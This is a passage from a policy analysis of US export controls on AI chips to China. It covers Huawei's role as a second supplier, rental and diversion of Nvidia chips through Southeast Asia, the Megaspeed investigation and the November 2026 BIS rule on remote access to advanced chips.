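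DeepSeek also kept trying to buy Nvidia chips, and Beijing conditionally cleared it to buy H200s in January and again in July. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese AI developer, still appeared to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. The move to Huawei therefore looks more like adding a second supplier than leaving Nvidia.

Other developers have made similar choices. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips had begun to run popular models and were starting to train them. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* finds real competition in chips for answering users, but says many companies still push for Nvidia hardware for training. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites a report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times that heavy training work favored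 chips such as the H100 and H200.

Meituan's LongCat is better evidence than V4 that Chinese companies can train large models without Nvidia. Meituan said its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something like it. LongCat performs below the leading models, and Meituan hasn't said how efficiently the chips worked. Still, a company that can train such a model on old domestic chips is less dependent on Nvidia than Lutnick assumed when he talked about addiction.

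### Two governments acting at once

DeepSeek's history fits the claim that American controls drove Chinese developers to Huawei. The company relied on Nvidia while it could buy the chips, lost legal access to the H20 in April 2025, and had a model working well on Huawei's chips a year later. But the same history is equally consistent with Beijing's industrial policy having driven the move. The Chinese government had been advising against the H20 since September 2024, had reportedly insisted that DeepSeek try Huawei's chips for training, and was still blocking nearly all H200s when V4 came out.

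Separating the two causes would require a long period in which only one government restricted the chips. The United States barred the H20 for about three months in 2025 before promising licenses, and Beijing was already discouraging purchases. Three months is too short to see an effect on production, since Epoch AI assumes it takes about five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Beijing's later refusal lasted longer, but Chinese companies knew throughout that Washington could change its policy again. A developer that switched to Huawei in early 2026 might have been obeying Beijing, protecting itself against another change in US policy, or both.

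American bans on Nvidia chips also give Huawei more customers, while bans on HBM and chipmaking equipment leave it with fewer chips to sell. Comparing Huawei's sales before and after the controls mixes these two effects. Demand for AI was also growing quickly, so Huawei would probably have sold more chips under any policy.

China's handling of payment cards suggests that Beijing might have protected its chipmakers even without American controls. Brookings describes how China refused in the early 2000s to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, even though their networks were better than that of the Chinese company UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard processed its first domestic payment there only in 2024, by which time UnionPay had caught up. No American ban had cut China off from payment cards, so Beijing evidently doesn't need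 one as a reason to protect a promising company. Chips matter more to the military than payment cards do, though, and American restrictions probably made it easier to win support for protection inside the Chinese government.

### What would support the dependence argument

If the dependence argument is right, Chinese developers with a steady supply of good Nvidia chips will do less to support Huawei. The best evidence for it would be a year or more in which both governments allowed sales freely and Chinese companies canceled Huawei orders, stopped maintaining software for its chips and left it with unsold stock. If Huawei still sold everything it made and developers kept their models running on both companies' chips, that would be strong evidence against it. Market share alone would not settle the question, because Nvidia's share could rise when more of its chips became available, even if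 Huawei grew as fast as before.

The H200 sales in late 2026 were slight evidence against the argument that sales slow Chinese chipmakers. Huawei had more demand than it could supply, and it brought its next products forward. But the sales equaled 8% of a year's Chinese output, which may have been too little to change anyone's plans, and a company expecting another cutoff would have kept working with Huawei anyway.

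Comparing Chinese companies with each other might reveal more. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in the summer, while other companies with American licenses were still waiting. If the two then cut back their work on Ascend software more than the others did, that would support the argument. The comparison could mislead, though, because Beijing made companies explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, so those it approved may already have found Huawei's chips the least useful.

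Nvidia's halt in November offers another test of whether the H200s were taking sales from Huawei. If they were, Huawei's sales should rise faster after the halt than its production of new chips can explain, as customers buy Ascends it could not sell before. If Huawei keeps selling everything it makes and has no unsold stock to clear, the H200s were probably adding to China's compute without slowing its chipmakers. The launch of the 960DT in early 2027 will make the result harder to interpret, because some customers may delay orders for older chips while they wait for it.

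## Rented and diverted chips

A Chinese company without any H200s can still train its models on American chips by renting them in a data center abroad or buying chips smuggled into China. Either way, it may get Blackwell chips, which have more than twice the H200's processing power and were never part of Trump's offer. A company that rents also avoids Beijing's import approval, the questions that come with an American license and the shortage of data center space in Hong Kong. Weak H200 sales are therefore a poor guide to how much American compute China uses.

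At the Chapel Hill press conference where he said China hadn't taken up the offer, Lutnick also called the enforcement of export controls "a bit of whack-a-mole", IANS reports. He described how one company leases a data center and then leases it out through other companies until an adversary gains access. He thought AI tools would help American authorities work out who was using data centers in the United States, but he did not propose a new rule.

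### How the chips reach Chinese users

Renting computing power is an ordinary business. The customer logs in over a network, uploads a model and its data, and pays by the hour or reserves a group of chips for a year. American export law mostly did not restrict this business until November 2026 because the chips stay where they are. BIS decided in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a customer who gets only the results of a calculation receives none of these. BIS would normally refuse Alibaba a license to install Blackwell chips in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could install the same chips and rent them all to Alibaba.

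Chinese companies have rented access to advanced chips for years. The speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting over the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. The U.S. government was slow to respond. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* says a new rule on remote access could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

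The intermediaries Lutnick described make the user hard to identify. Suppose a Singaporean company owns the chips and leases the whole data center to a second company, which sells blocks of time to a third, whose customer is a Chinese developer. The owner can truthfully say that it has one customer and that the customer isn't Chinese. To find the developer, an investigator has to get records from every company in the chain. Customs records don't help, because renting the chips doesn't move them across a border. If the authorities shut down one company in the chain, another can sign a new lease.

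Diversion is a separate, illegal trade. A buyer in a country where the chips need no license orders servers, names a local data center as the final user and ships some of the servers on to China. Singapore and Malaysia suited this because, until November, most sales there needed no American license, so BIS did not examine the buyer in advance. A company can also rent out part of a batch of servers and send the rest to China.

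### How much compute is involved

ChinaTalk's estimate is still the best public one. About 36% of the computing power it counted as available to Chinese companies was rented abroad and 16% was smuggled, so more than half came from sources that H200 licenses don't cover. The rented chips were equivalent to about 11 times the H200s that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October, and the smuggled chips to about five times.

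The rented and smuggled parts of the estimate are probably the least certain, since cloud companies rarely publish their customer lists and smuggled sales aren't publicly reported. Even if both figures were double the true amounts, the rented and smuggled total would still be about eight times the compute of that quarter's H200s.

Rented chips do not fully replace owned ones. The owner or a government can cut off access, and Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so a company can more easily train a model in Malaysia than serve its mainland users from there. That division suits a government that wants to protect its chipmakers. Companies such as ByteDance could train on Nvidia chips overseas while domestic suppliers sold to data centers in China, and Beijing could keep out the H200 with less harm to its AI industry. Beijing would probably have found it harder to keep refusing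 the H200 if Chinese companies had had no other way to use American chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, is at the center of the case that brought chip rental and suspected diversion to public attention. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. It rents computing power from these data centers, some of them in Malaysia, to Chinese companies. American officials also suspect it of sending advanced chips to China itself, which would have broken export law. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes both the rentals and the suspected diversion.

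Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information alleged in a headline that her ties to Jensen Huang had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The $7 billion is nearly three times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter of 2026, which were $2.4 billion.

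The significance of that headline depends on what "sales to China" means. If $7 billion worth of chips physically went to China, this would be smuggling on a scale that undermines Craig Singleton's argument that illicit chips arrive in lots too small for large-scale training. If the chips went to Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them there, the sales may have been legal, but they would add about as much to China's compute.

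The American investigation began long before the scandal. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had opened it in 2024 and, in May 2025, had asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", wording that does not yet assert a crime.

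Singapore's government also confirmed in November that it had looked into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may not have stayed there. Cooperation with Washington seems to have been poor after the joint inspections. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, Garekar reports. Its complaint was mainly about Super Micro, an American server maker and Nvidia partner that is part of a wider Singaporean inquiry into server purchases.

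When The New York Times reported on the American investigation in October 2025, Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe that chips had been diverted. According to the two departments, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. A site visit can confirm that servers were present on the day, but is much less useful for finding out who is logged in to them.

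### Jensen Huang's resignation

Garekar reports that Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy, became public on November 8, 2026. The relationship matters because Nvidia is responsible for checking its customers, and its chief executive was close to a former head of one that was under investigation. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang admitted the affair and then resigned on November 12.

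The affair does not show that Huang knew of any diversion. Bessent asked more broadly whether Nvidia had ignored warning signs that shell companies were passing its chips to China. According to Stanciuc, Bessent wanted answers from the board and its lawyers within ten days and said that the next chief executive should come from outside the company. Nvidia instead brought Huang back eleven days after he left. It had heard from senior officials first, so Bessent was probably not the only one with a view.

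### The dispute over Lutnick's conduct

The scandal also exposed a disagreement inside the administration about whether to act against Megaspeed and similar companies. Axios published two reports about it on November 11. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a clash between the two cabinet secretaries. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on six high-level sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them.

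According to that account, Trump approved action against suspected diversions of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on November 5, and each time the Commerce Department did not carry it out. In May, Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo warning about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, but one source said they "were refusing".

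On November 5 Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why his department had not imposed the controls. The others sided with Bessent, and Lutnick appeared to agree but muttered that he needed to check with the president. The group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Only Lutnick opposed them, warning of a trade war with China. Trump decided to go ahead with the controls. Outside the room, according to the sources, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but six days later nothing had happened.

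Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. The sources were anonymous, and at least some of them clearly disagreed with Lutnick, so their version of the dialogue may be slanted. But public remarks by Bessent and Trump support the outline of their account. Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. On November 16 Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, according to ABC News.

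Trump's remark makes it likely that there was a delay because of relations with China. It is less clear that Lutnick defied him. One official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met Trump privately to try to change his mind about the export limit. If he succeeded, the officials who thought the matter was closed had been overruled, and the delay was partly Trump's decision.

The reported August approval also gives new context to Lutnick's remark in Chapel Hill. He was asked only about easing controls, and he answered that no easing was needed. If Axios is right, the president had by then approved tighter controls twice, and Lutnick was their main opponent.

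It's hard to say what earlier action against Megaspeed would have achieved. Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to the joint statement. But a formal restriction would also have applied to distributors, server makers and secondhand dealers, and might have deterred other buyers. The authorities may have had reason to wait to avoid disturbing a criminal investigation, though that isn't the argument the sources attribute to Lutnick. The much larger rental business would have continued legally either way.

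### Cantor Fitzgerald

Some critics suspect that Lutnick's ties to Chinese companies and his friendship with Jensen Huang contributed to weak oversight, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Before joining the government, he ran Cantor Fitzgerald, a New York investment bank that held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump nominated him. Banks often hold shares for clients or to offset other positions, so that figure doesn't show how much Cantor stood to gain from Nvidia's success.

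A New York Times investigation, summarized by Stanciuc, found a more direct connection to the rental business. Lutnick handed Cantor to his sons, and the bank has worked with Southeast Asian data center companies that serve Chinese clients. One is Bitdeer, a Singaporean company building a data center called A201 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A201 may serve Tencent. In 2026, Cantor acted as a sales agent for a Bitdeer share offering of up to $1 billion.

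The Commerce Department said in 2025, in reply to earlier questions about Cantor, that Lutnick had complied with his ethics agreement. Bitdeer could legally have rented chips to Tencent at the time of the offering. The connection gives critics a fair reason to ask about Lutnick's motives, since a rule against such rentals would hurt a client of his sons' bank, but it is weak evidence of what those motives were. Concern for the trade truce, which Lutnick had defended in public since April, is enough to explain the reported delay.

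### The November rule

Five days after the Axios reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against remote access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text, and the order to issue it, to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (The administration officially uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

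The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Renting out computing power is not in itself an export, so the rule regulates it through the chips. A company needs a license to ship advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data center providing a "significant volume" of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will review applications case by case.

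A significant volume means a TPP above 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). These would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw a little under one megawatt before cooling. With Blackwell B200s, an operator would reach the limit at about 333 chips, or fewer than five racks of 72. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 H200s could repeat Meituan's LongCat training run in about four weeks. At the same efficiency, 758 would need about a year. The threshold would allow a small rental business but not the training of a leading model.

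The limit applies to all such customers of a data center together, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 H200s each would exceed it. BIS also combines the totals of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as a single whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading one training run over several connected buildings. An operator that buys chips for Japanese customers also needs a license to reassign those chips to Chinese customers later.

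A data center that was already providing this much compute to Chinese companies has until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions", which could mean it can't buy more American chips.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final users are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan says the reports are monthly. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

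The two requirements overlap, as some invented cases show. They assume that the chips are H200s.

| Data center | Chinese customers' use | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | None | No, but with reports to BIS |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 800 chips | Yes, because of the customers |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 700 chips | No |
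| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 800 chips | Yes, because of the customers |

Commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, do not need the data center license. Garekar says TikTok's local operations, for example, could benefit. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same security threat as large AI models. But ByteDance develops both, and both run on the same kinds of chip, so a data center relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

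### Objections to the rule

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the BIS rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could fairly object if BIS now treated its old contracts as violations. Wiley, another law firm, reads the rule as narrowing that opinion without entirely overturning it. Foreign operators would struggle to challenge BIS's position in court, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review of federal rules.

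BIS also issued the rule before taking public comments, as Johnson notes. A long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign new leases and operators time to stock up on chips. But it might also have exposed problems with the definition of linked data centers. Morrison Foerster thinks companies should raise such problems, and they can comment until January 19, 2027.

The heaviest burden will probably fall on Southeast Asia. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In Singapore, a local operator now needs a license for chips that Amazon, Microsoft or Google can bring in without one. This applies even to a local company with no Chinese customers, which may lose business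 to an American rival while it waits for approval.

American officials could answer that American companies are easier for them to supervise and still need a license to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. That is a reasonable defense of the exemption, but it doesn't solve the diplomatic problem. At the Chapel Hill press conference, Kratsios said the administration wanted to share American chips, models and applications with partners and allies. A Malaysian company that can't count on getting Nvidia chips has a reason to consider Huawei's, and Huawei is already exploring the Malaysian market.

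The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that earlier bills restricting remote access and AI exports would likely limit innovation in the United States as well as hinder adversaries. Under such restrictions, American cloud companies would lose some Chinese customers and spend more on checking the rest. But with demand for AI chips as high as it was in late 2026, they could probably rent the capacity to someone else.

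The rule may be hard for BIS to enforce. The rule requires data centers, chip manufacturers and exporters to check whether companies from the listed countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. This addresses the chain of leases that Lutnick described, but an operator is liable only if it has "knowledge" of the final use. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so an operator can't ignore obvious signs, but a well-made shell company may leave few of them.

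Chinese companies could also rent from many small data centers and stay below the threshold at each. This would work better for answering users than for training, because copies of a finished model can run separately, while the chips in a training run have to communicate. But replacing a million rented H100-equivalents this way would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centers. So unless BIS licenses most large-scale renting, the rule should reduce it considerably, even if operators find some ways around the rule.

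The rule also appears to leave out data centers in the United States, since chips installed there have not been exported. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over remote access to chips, but it has not become law. Until it does, a Chinese company might rent chips in Virginia that it can no longer rent in Johor, although the American authorities would find it easier to investigate on American soil.

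BIS threatens foreign countries with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under American export controls to discourage their governments from tolerating evasion. Singapore's government said it was studying the measure and did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Malaysia said its data centers must comply, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls there for better guidance and support for companies. Moolenaar, who had proposed letting Chinese customers rent limited computing power from American cloud companies, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

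In early December less than a fifth of the 90-day period had passed, so the rule had not yet had its main effect. The trade truce with China was due to expire on January 10, more than five weeks before the deadline for existing data centers. Because BIS can decide each application on its merits, the administration could approve more licenses if talks went well, without changing the rule.

### The rule and Lutnick's September position

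The rule is consistent with what Lutnick said in September, when he opposed further easing, because it eases nothing for China. It also does not change the H200 offer, so a Chinese company can still apply to buy the chips under the January terms. But he had spoken as though the controls could stay as they were, and had treated remote access as a problem to solve with better detection. Ten weeks later, his department issued a major tightening that it said other parts of the government had written.

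That tightening could make the H200 more attractive. In September, a Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia without asking either government for permission to import anything. If the rule removes much of that capacity, Alibaba and ByteDance have more reason to press Beijing to allow H200s in Hong Kong or on the mainland. China might then have responded differently to the offer, but Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China two days before the rule took effect.
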